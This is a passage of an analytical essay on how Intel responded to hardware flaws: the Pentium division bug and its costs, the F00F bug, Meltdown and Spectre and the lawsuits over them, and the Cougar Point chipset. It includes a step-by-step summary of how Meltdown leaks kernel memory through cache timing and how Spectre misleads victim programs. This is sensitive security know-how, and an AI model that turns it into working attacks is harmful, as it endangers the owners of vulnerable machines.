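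This account is persuasive about why owners were angry but less complete about Intel's conduct, because it treats the affair as a change in the company's surroundings. Intel chose to keep the error secret in the summer of 1994. Engineers and mathematicians, who knew that chips have flaws, were among its fiercest critics, and they objected mainly to the secrecy and the interviews. Michael Slater, the publisher of *Microprocessor Report*, told Hill that Intel's arrogant style of doing business had alienated many people and that "this was a chance for revenge."

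### What the $475 million covered

On 17 January 1995, Intel announced a charge of $475 million against its profit for the last quarter of 1994. According to its Form 10-K, the charge covered replacement costs, material for replacement chips, and a write-down of inventory. Intel told Hill that the inventory accounted for about half of the charge. The company had an estimated 1.5 million flawed chips in stock when it stopped selling them, and it locked them in a warehouse. Paul Otellini, Intel's head of marketing, said people wrote to him every day with ideas for using the chips, such as giving them to schools, but that the company would probably destroy them.

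So roughly $237 million went on chips that never reached an owner, or about $158 for each one. That is more than five times the analysts' figure for production cost, about $30 a chip, which the Los Angeles Times reported in December. At $30 each, the whole stock would have been worth $45 million. The analysts may have left out much of what it costs to run a chip factory, or the write-down may also have covered a lot of unfinished material, since Grove mentions "the materials we pulled off the line."

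The other half of the charge was an estimate of what exchanges would cost. Grove writes that when Intel made its offer, nobody at the company could even guess whether a few chips would come back or all of them. Intel deliberately estimated high to avoid taking another charge later and reliving the embarrassment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit*. Analysts had expected a charge of between $200 million and $400 million, The Moscow Times reported in *'Minor' Chip Flaw*.

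As soon as the charge was public, *Microprocessor Report*'s *Most Significant Bits* (1995) estimated 1.5 million returns, or 30 percent of the Pentiums in use, and 500,000 scrapped chips. Three months later, Hill's article gave almost exactly the reverse, with about 500,000 returns and 1.5 million chips in the warehouse. Both versions total two million chips, for an average charge of $237.50 per chip. Hill's is better supported because he had Intel's own statement about the inventory and reports from computer makers and shops about the returns.

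### How many owners asked

Hill put the number of flawed computers in use at 5.5 million. Consumers owned more than two-thirds of them, and industry executives estimated that at most 1 to 3 percent of these consumers were asking for a new chip. Large companies and other heavy users owned the rest and seemed to be replacing about 25 percent of theirs. The combined rate was under 10 percent, or about half a million chips.

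These figures are consistent. A quarter of 1.8 million business machines is about 460,000, and 1 to 3 percent of 3.7 million home machines is between 37,000 and 110,000. Businesses therefore made at least four-fifths of the requests, though they owned no more than a third of the computers.

Convenience explains part of the difference. Intel's service companies and the computer makers would visit a business with ten or more Pentium machines of the same type, but they usually expected consumers to fit the chip at home or take the computer to a service centre. Intel's *Pentium® Processor Replacement Program* (1998), a later guide for owners, describes the procedure. Owners had to run a program to confirm the flaw and then order the replacement by telephone, because Intel took no orders over the internet. Those who wanted to fit the chip themselves gave a credit card number and had 30 days to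 return the old one. Intel ground up the returned chips to recover their gold, tungsten and aluminium.

But inconvenience can hardly explain why at least about 97 percent of consumers did nothing. Most had probably accepted that the bug would not affect them. Packard Bell, the largest seller of Pentium computers for the home, had a return rate well below 1 percent up to January. ARS, a market-research firm, surveyed three large retail chains and found that customers were replacing about 3 percent of Pentium computers for all reasons combined, which was at the low end of normal for any computer. One analyst told Hill that his in-laws had been extremely worried about their new Pentium but stopped asking about it once Intel said they could return it.

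Intel never confirmed Hill's take-up rate, and he was writing less than four months into an offer that had no closing date and was still open in May 1998. The final rate must be somewhat higher than his, though owners were steadily replacing their whole computers. Some later accounts are much less accurate. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* that the company had to replace millions of chips. Hill's figures don't support that, and neither does Grove, who writes of "hundreds of thousands."

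### The bill at other take-up rates

Replacing the chips could have cost Intel much more than it eventually did. The table applies the replacement-cost formula to Hill's figure of 5.5 million computers. The results are illustrative because Intel never published its cost per exchange. One column assumes that an exchange cost $158, the same as a scrapped chip, and the other uses $200, which Banks gave as the upper limit. Both columns use $237.5 million for scrapped stock.

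| Owners who ask | Chips exchanged | Total at $158 each | Total at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 165,000 | $264 million | $271 million |
| 9% (Hill's estimate) | 500,000 | $317 million | $338 million |
| 27% | 1.5 million | $475 million | $538 million |
| 100% | 5.5 million | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion |

At $158 each, the charge would have paid for 1.5 million exchanges, enough for 27 percent of owners. That is close to the 25 percent that some people had predicted, according to Hill, and may be roughly what Intel was preparing for. If only half a million owners asked for an exchange, Intel set aside about $160 million too much.

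The table leaves out the sales that Intel lost by giving chips away. Corrected Pentiums were scarce in December 1994, with a 60-day wait for replacements even before the open offer, and computer makers were paying $500 to $1,000 for each one. Half a million replacements could have displaced sales worth $250 million to $500 million, if Intel would otherwise have sold every chip. This cost shrank quickly, and in May 1998 Intel valued the same processors at $89 to $131 in its guide. The lifetime offer therefore probably saved Intel money as well as calming people down, because a chip was much cheaper to replace after several years than on the first day.

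### The charge against Intel's profits

Intel could afford the charge, which came to about 4 percent of its 1994 revenue of $11.5 billion. Profit before tax was $3.6 billion. Without the charge, it would have been nearly $4.1 billion, or 13 percent higher.

After tax, the charge came to about $300 million, or 70 cents a share. Profit for the quarter fell to $372 million; without the charge, it would have been around $670 million. Profit for the year was $2.29 billion, almost the same as in 1993, when it would otherwise have risen about 13 percent. Grove compared the charge to half a year's research and development budget, but it was closer to five months' worth of the $1.1 billion Intel spent on research and development in 1994.

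Hill suggested that the low take-up might let Intel reverse part of the charge, adding the unspent money back to its profits. Intel declined to comment. Its discussion of the 1995 results in the Form 10-K describes the charge and its effect on inventory but mentions no reversal. The unusual gains it lists for that year came from a legal settlement and the sale of shares. An unreported reversal would be hard to detect, however, because even $160 million, spread through the cost of sales, would have raised Intel's 1995 profit margin by only one percentage point.

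### Whether an immediate offer would have cost less

Hill concluded that Intel could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by replacing chips without questions from the start. He reasoned that owners objected to the company's attitude, not the defect, so few would have accepted the offer.

Fewer exchanges alone could not have saved that much. In the table, half a million exchanges account for only about $80 million to $100 million, which is the most Intel could have saved if nobody had asked for one. The scrapped inventory cost more. For Hill's claim to be true, a prompt offer would have had to keep the flawed chips saleable, so that Intel could sell off its stock over the winter.

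That is possible. Before 12 December, computer makers were still taking the chips and shoppers were still buying the machines, and the replacement offer would have been a kind of guarantee. If Intel had sold all 1.5 million chips in its warehouse, 7 million would have been in use, and at Hill's take-up rate and $158 an exchange, the bill would have been about $100 million. It would have exceeded $475 million only if more than 43 percent of owners had asked for a replacement.

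In late 1994, a replacement rate above 43 percent did not look absurd. When Intel made its offer, Banks predicted that the company would ship 8 million flawed chips, and that all 3 million corporate buyers and 1 million of the 5 million consumers, or 50 percent of the total, would eventually want replacements. By the following April, the number of chips replaced was only about an eighth of what he had predicted, but Intel had no better forecast.

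The low rate also followed six weeks of news about how rarely the bug occurred. A store manager told the Los Angeles Times on the day of the reversal that most customers already knew it would not affect them. More owners might have accepted if Intel had made the offer in early November, before anyone had explained the risk. They would have had to wait, because Intel had few corrected chips then.

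An immediate offer would probably have been cheaper, but the saving is uncertain and depended on other companies continuing to buy a product with a known flaw. Switching production to the corrected chip sooner would have been a surer way to save money. Intel knew about the error by June, and its Pentium shipments doubled between the third quarter and the fourth, so it must have shipped a large share of the flawed chips after it knew.

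### Whether the affair helped the brand

Some Intel executives told Hill that the affair had created more awareness of the Pentium than money could buy. A reasonable version of this argument is that Intel showed it would stand behind its product at a price few rivals could afford, which gave customers a reason to trust the "Intel Inside" label. On this view, people would remember that Intel replaced the chips and forget that it had first refused.

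Sales of Pentium computers continued to set records in December 1994, in the middle of the crisis, according to Intel's annual report for that year. Tech Monitor reported that orders for the Pentium overtook those for the 486 in value for the first time that quarter. In 1995, Intel's revenue rose 41 percent to $16.2 billion, which the company credited to demand for Pentium machines. The number of computers sold worldwide grew by about 25 percent that year.

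This shows that the damage was small, but not that Intel benefited, because its sales were growing strongly before the affair and it was cutting prices and expanding production throughout. Customers unhappy with Intel also had few alternatives. Slater described its position in chips for the most popular software as close to a monopoly. Intel's executives, who had just spent $475 million, also had a strong reason to look for a benefit.

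The affair also did harm that sales figures do not measure. *Microprocessor Report* pointed out that it had taken up nearly two months of Intel's management time, that computer makers had taken the blame for a problem they did not cause, and that software companies had to rewrite their programs. It expected technical buyers to remember the cover-up after consumers had forgotten it.

### What changed afterwards

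Intel agreed to publish its list of Pentium errata, which the trade press had been requesting for years. Its motive was partly defensive. If people could see that every processor had dozens of minor flaws, the next flaw would shock them less.

Chip makers also began to rely more on formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design gives the right result for every possible input. This suits dividers particularly well, because testing can only sample the possible pairs of numbers, and most samples will miss an error as rare as the Pentium's. By 1996, researchers had developed a version that could check the kind of division the Pentium used. Intel later used formal methods extensively on the Pentium 4, and in 2008 it made them its main way of validating a processor design.

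After scrapping 1.5 million chips, Intel also had more reason to value microcode updates, which can repair a processor without replacing it. The affair probably did not inspire them, because Intel was already testing parts of the Pentium Pro, its first processor to accept such updates, when it discovered the error.

In the February 1995 editorial that compared chips with cars, Microprocessor Report noted that Intel had been careful not to say which flaws deserve a replacement. Intel's guarantee covered only the division error. Owners of a flawed Pentium could exchange it if they cited that error, even if their real reason was different. Owners of a corrected Pentium had no right to a replacement, whatever other bugs the chip contained. The editorial predicted that a few customers would be worried enough by something on the errata list to demand new chips again.

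It argued for equal treatment because all owners had paid for a chip without the flaw, even if some needed one more than others. This is the best objection to the November policy, and it holds even if Intel's engineers judged every caller's needs correctly. But a maker that follows this rule must offer replacements to everyone or no one, even though replacing chips only for the few mathematicians at real risk would have been by far the cheapest way to prevent most of the harm.

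### Two flaws in 1997

Intel faced the question twice in 1997, and both times it left the chips in use.

In May, Intel acknowledged an arithmetic flaw in the Pentium Pro and the new Pentium II. The chips sometimes made an error when converting a floating-point number to an integer. High, still the company's spokesman, said home users would most likely notice it, if at all, as slightly distorted images in games, but that it could also affect some financial software. Intel said software upgrades could fix the problem, and that software companies would notify their customers and post the upgrades online. High said the company did not think it would have to replace any chips.

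This appeared to be the same kind of flaw as the division error, a rare arithmetic mistake that mattered to only a few owners. This time, though, Intel spoke to the press while it was still assessing the effects, and it did not ask owners to prove anything. Investors were calm, and Intel's shares rose by 75 cents that day, whereas on 30 November 1994, amid rumours of a recall, they had fallen by $2.375. Many more owners could also download a fix than in 1994.

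In November 1997, people on the internet began to circulate a short instruction that could freeze any original Pentium or Pentium MMX until someone restarted the computer. They called the flaw the F00F bug, after the instruction's first two bytes in hexadecimal. The instruction is supposed to compare a value in the processor with one in memory. If a program names a location inside the processor instead, the chip should reject the instruction and hand control to the operating system.

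The trouble came from a prefix that locks the chip's connection to memory until the chip has finished one read and one write. The flawed chip kept the lock on while it looked up the location of the operating system's error routine. It then blocked everything except the write that was supposed to follow, but no write was due, so the computer froze. Any program could cause this without special permission. Users could lose unsaved work, and on a shared machine, one user could shut out all the others.

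For an owner of such a machine, this flaw was worse than the division error. But Intel knew of no commercial software that contained the instruction, so almost every freeze would be deliberate, and the operating system could prevent it. One workaround Intel proposed was to split the table of error routines across two blocks of memory and mark the first block as missing. When the chip tried to look up the routine, it had to handle the missing block first, and the extra memory accesses released the lock.

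Operating system makers adopted workarounds of this kind, and Intel corrected the circuit in a later stepping. In 1994, every software company had needed to build the division fix into its own programs, but a single change to the operating system protected every program on the computer from the F00F bug, including those their makers no longer updated.

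## Meltdown and Spectre: why Intel did not replace the chips

In January 2018, news leaked of two security flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most of the processors in use. They let a hostile program read other people's passwords, whereas the F00F bug had let such a program freeze a computer. Intel again did not replace the chips, although this time the flaws mattered to almost every owner.

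### Working ahead of the program

Meltdown and Spectre both exploit a method processors use to save time. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. While it waits, a modern chip carries out later instructions that are ready to run, a technique called out-of-order execution.

Sometimes the missing value determines what the program should do next. The chip then predicts the outcome from what happened before, saves a checkpoint of its working values and continues along the predicted path, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the chip keeps the results and avoids the wait. Otherwise, it discards the work and restores the checkpoint.

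Data that the chip fetches during discarded work stays in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Designers had assumed that discarded work was harmless because it never changed a program's results. A program can't inspect the cache directly, but it can time a read, and a fast read means the data was already in the cache.

### How Meltdown reads forbidden memory

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and ordinary programs may not read its memory. Until 2018, operating systems still kept the kernel's memory in every running program's address space, because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. They relied on the processor to check a permission bit and refuse access. The kernel's region usually included most or all of the computer's physical memory, and therefore the data of every other program.

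Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed how a program could get around the permission check:

1. The program sets up a table of 256 pages, one for each value a byte can have, and makes sure that none of it is in the cache.
2. It asks for a byte of kernel memory. The processor fetches the byte before it has acted on the permission check.
3. In that short gap, the processor starts the next instruction, which reads the table page whose number equals the secret byte.
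4. The processor then rejects the request and discards the results, but the page stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read from each of the 256 pages. The fast one reveals the byte.

The forbidden request would normally end the program, so the attacker catches the error or makes the request from a disposable copy of the program. In a preliminary test with a known value of 84, only page 84 loaded quickly.

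Lipp and colleagues repeated these steps to copy memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a program could copy 8 gigabytes in about four and a half hours without needing special permission or a bug in the operating system.

### How Spectre misleads another program

Spectre makes the victim's own program read the secret. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that looks up item x in a list after checking that x is not past the end. The attacker first supplies valid values of x, which trains the chip to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then makes sure that the list's length is not in the cache and supplies a value far past the end.

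While the chip waits for the length, it continues the lookup. It reads whatever is at that place in memory and uses the value to choose an entry in a second table. When the length arrives, the chip discards the work, but the chosen entry stays in the cache, where the attacker can detect it.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker trains the part of the chip that predicts where a program will jump. The victim program then briefly runs a fragment of its own code that the attacker chose.

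Kocher and colleagues used Spectre to read the whole memory of a test program they had written. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data belonging to the browser that ran it. This was alarming because browsers run JavaScript from almost every website a user visits. Spectre is harder to use than Meltdown, since the attacker has to tailor it to the victim's software. It is also harder to block, because any program can contain the vulnerable code.

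### Why frequency no longer measured the risk

Intel and IBM could estimate how often a spreadsheet user would encounter the division error because it occurred by chance. An attacker can trigger Meltdown on purpose, as often as they like, so there is no comparable figure to Intel's estimate of one division error every 27,000 years.

Anyone with a password was a possible victim of Meltdown and Spectre, whereas the Pentium division bug mainly affected a few mathematicians. *How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns* (Pressman, 2018) explains that the risk was greatest on cloud servers, where programs from several customers run on the same chip.

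The Pentium bug was worse than Meltdown and Spectre in one way, because it could spoil a calculation on any computer with the flawed chip. Meltdown and Spectre are harmless on a machine that runs only trusted programs, though few machines in 2018 did.

### The chips with the flaws

Lipp and colleagues found that Meltdown worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Their website listed nearly every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially vulnerable, except Itanium chips and Atom chips from before 2013. A reader quoted that passage in the comments on Slashdot's *Nope, No Intel Chip Recall After Spectre and Meltdown, CEO Says*. The researchers could not make the full attack work on AMD chips or on Arm-designed chips, which run most phones. Other readers pointed out that Arm had since confirmed the flaw in some of its designs.

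Spectre affected a much wider range of processors than Meltdown. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen chips and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips. They estimated that billions of devices contained vulnerable processors.

### Krzanich's case against a recall

Intel had known of the problem for about seven months. A Google security team reported it in June 2017, and by early July Intel and other chip makers understood its extent. According to Pressman, the companies always planned to issue software fixes first and build protection into later chips.

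Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, ruled out a recall in January 2018, in an interview with the technology site CNET that Slashdot summarized. "This is very very different from FDIV," he said, referring to the Pentium bug by the name of the chip's division instruction. He argued that Intel could fix the new flaws and that the first patches were already arriving. He also called the press coverage overblown. Intel promised patches for most of its recent products within about a week and was asking computer makers which older products it should patch next.

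Krzanich's argument was about the patches. Intel may have had at least three other reasons not to replace the chips: there were too many of them, it had nothing to replace them with, and its rivals' chips had part of the same problem.

### Whether the patches were enough

For Meltdown, Krzanich had a good case. Operating system developers could use kernel page table isolation, a technique originally meant to hide the kernel's location from attackers. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that this technique takes the kernel out of each program's address space, which leaves Meltdown almost nothing to read. Lipp and colleagues found that an early version, called KAISER, largely stopped the attack. The makers of Windows, Linux and Apple's OS X had versions ready to release.

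The Pentium division bug in 1994 and Meltdown in 2018 both had workarounds, but the Meltdown patch was much easier to distribute. Like the F00F workaround, it needed only a change to the operating system, which most computers could receive over the internet by 2018.

Krzanich's case was weaker for Spectre. The Meltdown patch did not stop it, and Kocher and colleagues wrote that only makeshift countermeasures were possible, and only in some cases. They thought a sound solution required new processor designs. If patches had been Intel's only reason for refusing to replace chips, it should have been more willing to replace them for Spectre, but it treated the two flaws alike.

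### Whether there were too many chips

A general offer to replace the chips would have been very expensive. Suppose that one billion flawed Intel chips were in use and that each exchange cost $158, the figure that fits Intel's 1994 charge. The total would have been about $14 billion if 9 percent of owners had asked for a replacement, the share that Hill's figures suggest for the Pentium, and $158 billion if all of them had.

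If Intel had offered to replace the chips affected by Meltdown, a larger share of owners would probably have accepted than did with the Pentium, because Intel could not have assured most of them that the flaw would never affect them. The free new processor would also have been faster than the old one, which would have tempted even people who were not worried about security.

Too many chips were affected for Intel to offer everyone a replacement, but that doesn't explain why it offered none. It could have limited an offer to chips it sold after June 2017, by which time it knew about the flaws, or to the cloud companies most at risk. It did treat chips differently by age when it issued patches.

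### Whether Intel had anything to offer instead

Intel had no corrected processor in January 2018, whereas in November 1994 it already had samples of a corrected Pentium. Pressman reported in March that the first redesigned chips would be new eighth-generation Core processors, due in the second half of the year, followed by server chips code-named Cascade Lake in the fourth quarter. In early September, Enderle (2018) wrote in *Intel Actions on Security/Performance Problems Should Drive Recall and Government Oversight* that Intel still had no chip on the market without these flaws. Enderle, a technology analyst, was arguing for a recall, so he had no reason to make excuses for Intel.

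Intel could have promised to supply replacement chips later, as it did in 1994, but that promise would have been much harder to keep in 2018. Intel had fixed the Pentium by correcting one table, whereas Meltdown affected many generations of processors. A new processor generally doesn't fit an old motherboard, so Intel would have had to redesign old chips and start making them again, or replace whole computers.

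Replacing the chips might not have solved the problem either. Researchers have since found many related flaws, including Foreshadow, ZombieLoad and RIDL, and in August 2023 Intel acknowledged another, Downfall. According to the federal court's summary in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2024), buyers who sued over Downfall alleged that it affected the ninth to eleventh generations of Intel's chips, which were supposed to have the redesigned hardware. If that is right, an owner who had exchanged a chip in late 2018 would have received one with a related flaw.

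### Whether it helped that rivals had the same problem

In 1994, only Intel's chips had the division error, and IBM had a competing processor to sell. In 2018, Spectre also affected chips from AMD and the makers of phone chips, so none of them could offer buyers an unaffected alternative. This probably reduced the pressure on Intel.

Spectre also affected competitors' chips, but that can't have been the decisive reason Intel didn't replace its own, because Meltdown was largely limited to Intel. Buyers who cared mainly about Meltdown could have switched to AMD, and Intel still didn't offer them replacements. People may have overlooked the difference between the two flaws because they were disclosed together and often discussed as one.

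Investors did not expect customers to leave. Intel's shares fell when the news leaked, but by mid-March they were up 12 percent for the year, compared with 3 percent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Some analysts thought the flaws would increase sales because companies would buy new chips with built-in protection. Krzanich told Pressman he expected a negligible effect either way.

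The lack of a corrected chip is the strongest of the four explanations, because without one Intel could not have exchanged processors in January 2018 even if it had wanted to. The patches allowed Intel to wait. If Meltdown had stayed unpatched until the autumn, cloud companies could hardly have kept renting out shared machines.

### What the patches cost, and who paid

The patches removed shortcuts that designers had introduced for speed. With the kernel out of a program's address space, the processor has to switch memory maps whenever the program calls the operating system. Programs that constantly read files or use the network do this often, so they slow down more than programs that mostly calculate.

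The slowdown also depended on the age of the computer. Pressman cites a test of a computer with a Core i7 processor from Intel's recent Kaby Lake generation, in which most applications slowed by less than 10 percent. He thought users would barely notice. Microsoft warned that computers with five-year-old Haswell processors and Windows 7 or 8 would slow down much more.

A slowdown of a few percent was easier for a home user to ignore than for the operator of a busy data centre. If each patched server did 10 percent less work, a company with 100 fully loaded servers would need about 11 more to do the same work. The company would have to pay for the extra servers itself, and might well buy them from a manufacturer that used Intel processors.

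The first patches also had faults. One of Intel's updates for Spectre made some computers freeze or restart without warning. The problem affected a tiny proportion of machines, but enough to alarm computer makers, and Intel temporarily withdrew the update. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the company's work "pure garbage." Ronak Singhal, who oversaw the design of Intel's processors, told Pressman that the patches relied on techniques Intel had never used in its software before.

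Intel issued corrected updates a few weeks later. On 15 March, it announced that it had patches for every chip it had made in the previous five years. These did not cover some older chips affected by Meltdown, but the owners of those chips could still protect themselves from Meltdown through the operating system.

Withdrawing the faulty update cost far less than taking back chips would have, and affected owners could go back to the earlier version. But until the new version arrived, they had to choose between an unstable computer and one open to Spectre.

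Intel paid its engineers to work on the problem around the clock across several time zones, and it paid for a new security group that Krzanich set up afterwards. Operating system developers wrote and tested their own patches. Owners were left with slower computers, and Intel did not compensate them.

### The argument for a recall

Enderle argued for a recall in September 2018, after Intel had released a patch for Foreshadow. He said that people buy a processor for its performance, so they deserve compensation if they need a patch that destroys that performance. He thought a new processor would be the easiest form of compensation. He compared Intel to a car maker that responds to exploding engines by switching off four of the eight cylinders.

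He was also angry that the patch's licence forbade anyone who installed it from publishing measurements of its effect on speed. The complaint was serious because owners can't judge whether a mitigation is acceptable if nobody may tell them how much it slows their computers. Intel removed the condition after people protested online.

His other evidence was thin. He gave no measurements of the slowdown, and the Kaby Lake test suggests that the comparison with half an engine greatly exaggerated it for many users. He also conceded that Intel had no unaffected chip to hand out, so a recall was impossible for the time being. He estimated that a recall would cost well over ten times as much as in 1994, or more than $4.75 billion. At $158 per chip, $4.75 billion would pay for about 30 million exchanges, only 3 percent of an assumed billion chips.

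Enderle's premise supports a refund better than a recall. If owners had lost 10 percent of the speed they paid for, Intel could have returned part of the price without making new chips. Consumers have sought money in US courts on similar grounds, so far with little success.

### The lawsuits over Meltdown and Spectre

The disclosure led to many lawsuits, which the courts combined into one case in Oregon. The case covered Intel chips from 2006 onward and lasted nearly five years, according to Williams & Connolly (2023), the law firm that represented Intel.

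The owners' main complaint was that Intel had sold the chips without disclosing the flaws. As the courts interpreted California law, a company must disclose a defect only if the defect matters to buyers and is "central to the product's function," and only if the company has also done something further, such as actively concealing it. The district judge found that the flaws were not central to the chips' function, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). The appeals judges wrote that security might well matter to buyers, but that nobody had alleged the processors ever stopped working as the "brains" of their computers.

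This test makes it hard to sue over almost any security flaw in a chip. It might even have protected Intel in 1994. Some courts apply it strictly and ask whether the defect makes the product useless to every consumer, and nearly all owners of a flawed Pentium could use it well. But the bug plainly concerned the chip's ability to compute. Intel settled the Pentium lawsuits, so no court decided the question in those cases.

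The owners also argued that Intel had acted unfairly by selling chips while it kept the flaws secret and prepared patches. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo*, a narrowed version of this claim, which lasted longer than the others, survived three attempts to dismiss it before the district judge reconsidered and rejected it in 2022.

Technology industry groups had filed a brief supporting Intel, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Ninth Circuit Avoids Vulnerability Disclosure Precedent Following Amicus Brief*. They feared a ruling that would force companies to reveal security flaws before fixing them. That fear was reasonable, since early disclosure would have told attackers what to look for. The secrecy of 1994 lacked this justification, because nobody could use the division bug to steal from a chip's owner. Even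 so, the 2017 delay in disclosure let Intel keep selling chips at full price to people who might otherwise have waited.

The Ninth Circuit also weighed the speed lost to the patches against their benefit, at least partial protection from attacks, and held that the owners had not plausibly shown that the harm was greater. The owners also complained that Intel had told a news outlet that the problem was industry-wide. The court answered that AMD had publicly denied this, so a reasonable consumer would not have been misled. Similar suits against AMD and Apple failed too.

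### The lawsuit over Downfall

Six days after the Ninth Circuit's decision, five people filed a new class action in California over Downfall, an attack that exploits instructions that perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. In *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2023), they alleged that Intel's patch slowed some important tasks by up to 50 percent.

These plaintiffs seemed to have a better case than the owners in Oregon, because they had bought their computers after Meltdown and Spectre became public. They alleged that outsiders had warned Intel in mid-2018 about attacks on these instructions, and that Intel had kept selling vulnerable chips for years. They said their own consumer surveys showed that the flaw reduced a chip's value by 85 percent.

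Judge Haywood Gilliam of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their complaint in August 2024 but allowed them to revise it. He accepted that the flaw could matter to buyers and called disclosure a close question. But he found, like the courts in the earlier case, that the chips still did their basic job. He also declined to treat the slow patch as a second defect, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown that it was inevitable when Intel sold the chips.

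Other claims failed for reasons that had little to do with security. California law generally does not let buyers sue for negligence when a defect has cost them only money, and the judge regarded the processor and the computer around it as one product. Two plaintiffs' implied warranty claims failed because they had bought from shops, and the law required them to have bought directly from Intel.

In their revised complaint, the plaintiffs argued that a processor's central function is to run several programs at once while keeping their data apart. That is a fair description of what Meltdown and its successors undermine. In August 2025, Judge Gilliam rejected the argument in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* and dismissed all the nationwide claims for good. He concluded that the chips remained usable, since the plaintiffs themselves had said that billions of them were in use and that the errors were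 not apparent to users.

The judge let claims under the laws of Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota continue, because Intel had argued against them too briefly. He told the plaintiffs to decide whether to pursue those claims or appeal, and invited Intel to challenge the claims again with fuller arguments.

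## Two chips that wore out: Cougar Point in 2011 and Raptor Lake in 2024

Two Intel products had flaws that grew worse with use, unlike the Pentium division error and Meltdown. In both, too much voltage slowly damaged part of the chip's clock circuitry. Intel stopped shipping a support chip code-named Cougar Point three weeks after computers containing it went on sale, and budgeted $700 million to repair and replace it. When a family of processors code-named Raptor Lake began to wear out, Intel refused a recall and offered a longer warranty. The physical faults were so similar that Intel's different responses must have come mostly from something else.

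### A transistor left over from an earlier design

A chipset is a support chip on the motherboard that connects the processor to drives and other devices. Cougar Point was the chipset for Intel's second-generation Core processors, code-named Sandy Bridge. It had six SATA ports, which connect disk and DVD drives. Ports 0 and 1 could carry 6 gigabits a second, and ports 2 to 5 could carry 3.

A chip's digital circuits work in step with a clock, a regular electrical pulse carried by a branching network called a clock tree. The fast and slow ports had separate clock trees. Intel traced the problem to a single transistor in the clock tree for the slower ports, according to *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011), which drew on a call with Intel vice president Steve Smith. The transistor's insulating layer was very thin, so that a very low voltage could switch it on, but the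 design applied too high a voltage. More current leaked through than Intel expected, and in some chips the leakage could increase over time until the slower ports failed.

The transistor was left over from an earlier design and served no purpose, so Intel could correct the chip by cutting off the transistor's voltage, which meant changing only the metal wiring. Early test versions did not have the fault. It first appeared in the B stepping, the only version Intel sold.

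A computer with a worn port might stop recognizing a drive at startup. The drive's data would be safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments*.

Heat and high voltage speed up this kind of wear, so engineers can simulate years of use in a short test. Tom's Hardware reported that the chipset had passed Intel's own validation and that computer makers' more demanding tests exposed the fault, though Intel's announcement of 31 January 2011 attributed the discovery to "ongoing quality assurance". Intel therefore could not correct the design without telling anyone, as it had done with the Pentium in the summer of 1994.

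### $87.50 a chip, or $1,750 a failure

According to SecurityWeek's *Intel Identifies Chipset Design Flaw*, computers with the flawed chipset had been on sale only since 9 January, and Intel believed relatively few consumers had one. Intel expected to start delivering corrected chips in late February and to return to full volume in April.

Intel had shipped about 8 million of the chipsets, so its $700 million budget came to $87.50 each. Shimpi pointed out that this was nearly the price of a whole motherboard. The chipset is soldered to the board, so a repair meant removing it or supplying a new board, and the budget also had to cover transport, labour and any compensation for computer makers.

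Intel expected about 5 percent of systems to develop the problem over three years. That is about 400,000 of the 8 million, so the cost was about $1,750 for each failure Intel expected to prevent.

The calculation is rough. Shimpi put the risk at 5 percent or more for a desktop computer that used all six ports, and said it would rise the longer the owner used them. Smith put it at under 5 percent for notebooks, according to *Lessons Learned*, an article in CRN, a trade magazine for computer resellers. The $700 million was also an estimate, made on the day of the announcement, before Intel found a use for some of the flawed chips. In February, Intel resumed shipments at the request of computer makers, but only for computers that the flaw would not affect, such as notebooks that used only ports 0 and 1. Intel's statement suggests that it was shipping the old chip for these computers, though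 CRN thought the quick resumption showed how simple the correction was.

ITPro's *Sandy Bridge chipset flaw costs Intel* reported that Intel also expected to lose about $300 million in sales while it changed over production. Burt (2011) put the total at more than $1 billion. This was more than the Pentium affair had cost, but Intel had grown. Intel's annual report gives 2010 revenue as $43.6 billion, so the $700 million was about 1.6 percent of a year's revenue, compared with about 4 percent for the Pentium affair in 1994.

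Burt and CRN both called this a recall. Intel told Shimpi that it was not a "full blown recall", and there was a real difference. Intel told consumers that they could keep using their computers while they arranged a repair with the manufacturer, and it had no reason to take back computers that used only the safe ports. But it went further than its Pentium offer of December 1994, because it stopped sales and agreed to take back chips that computer makers had already bought. Its response was somewhere between replacing chips on request and taking every unit back.

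### Why Intel replaced chips that would mostly have lasted

Intel could have waited for the ports to fail. Most of the motherboards already carried a three-year warranty. If Intel had paid $87.50 for each of the 400,000 expected failures, it would have spent $35 million, a twentieth of what it budgeted. On these figures, waiting would have been far cheaper even if each failure had cost several times as much to fix.

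The computer makers probably made that choice impossible, because they would have had to knowingly sell machines with about a one in twenty chance of failing and handle the returns under their own warranties. In 1994 IBM, a large customer, had lost patience and halted shipments of its Pentium computers, but this time Intel halted shipments itself.

CRN credited the lessons of the Pentium affair for Intel's quick disclosure, noting that the company told everyone concerned at once in a conference call. Intel may well have learned from 1994, but it also had other reasons to act quickly, since others had already found this flaw and news travelled much faster than it had then. Michael Oh, the president of a Boston computer business, told CRN that a modern technology company had to admit such problems immediately.

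The replacement was also unusually practical. Intel knew which companies had bought the chips, and many of the chips had not yet reached an owner. The corrected wiring took days to design and a few weeks to manufacture, whereas in 2018 Intel had no unaffected processor to offer. No software update could have stopped the wear, because the excess voltage was built into the circuit. Shimpi advised owners to use only ports 0 and 1 until they got a new board, which worked as a stopgap for those with no more than two drives.

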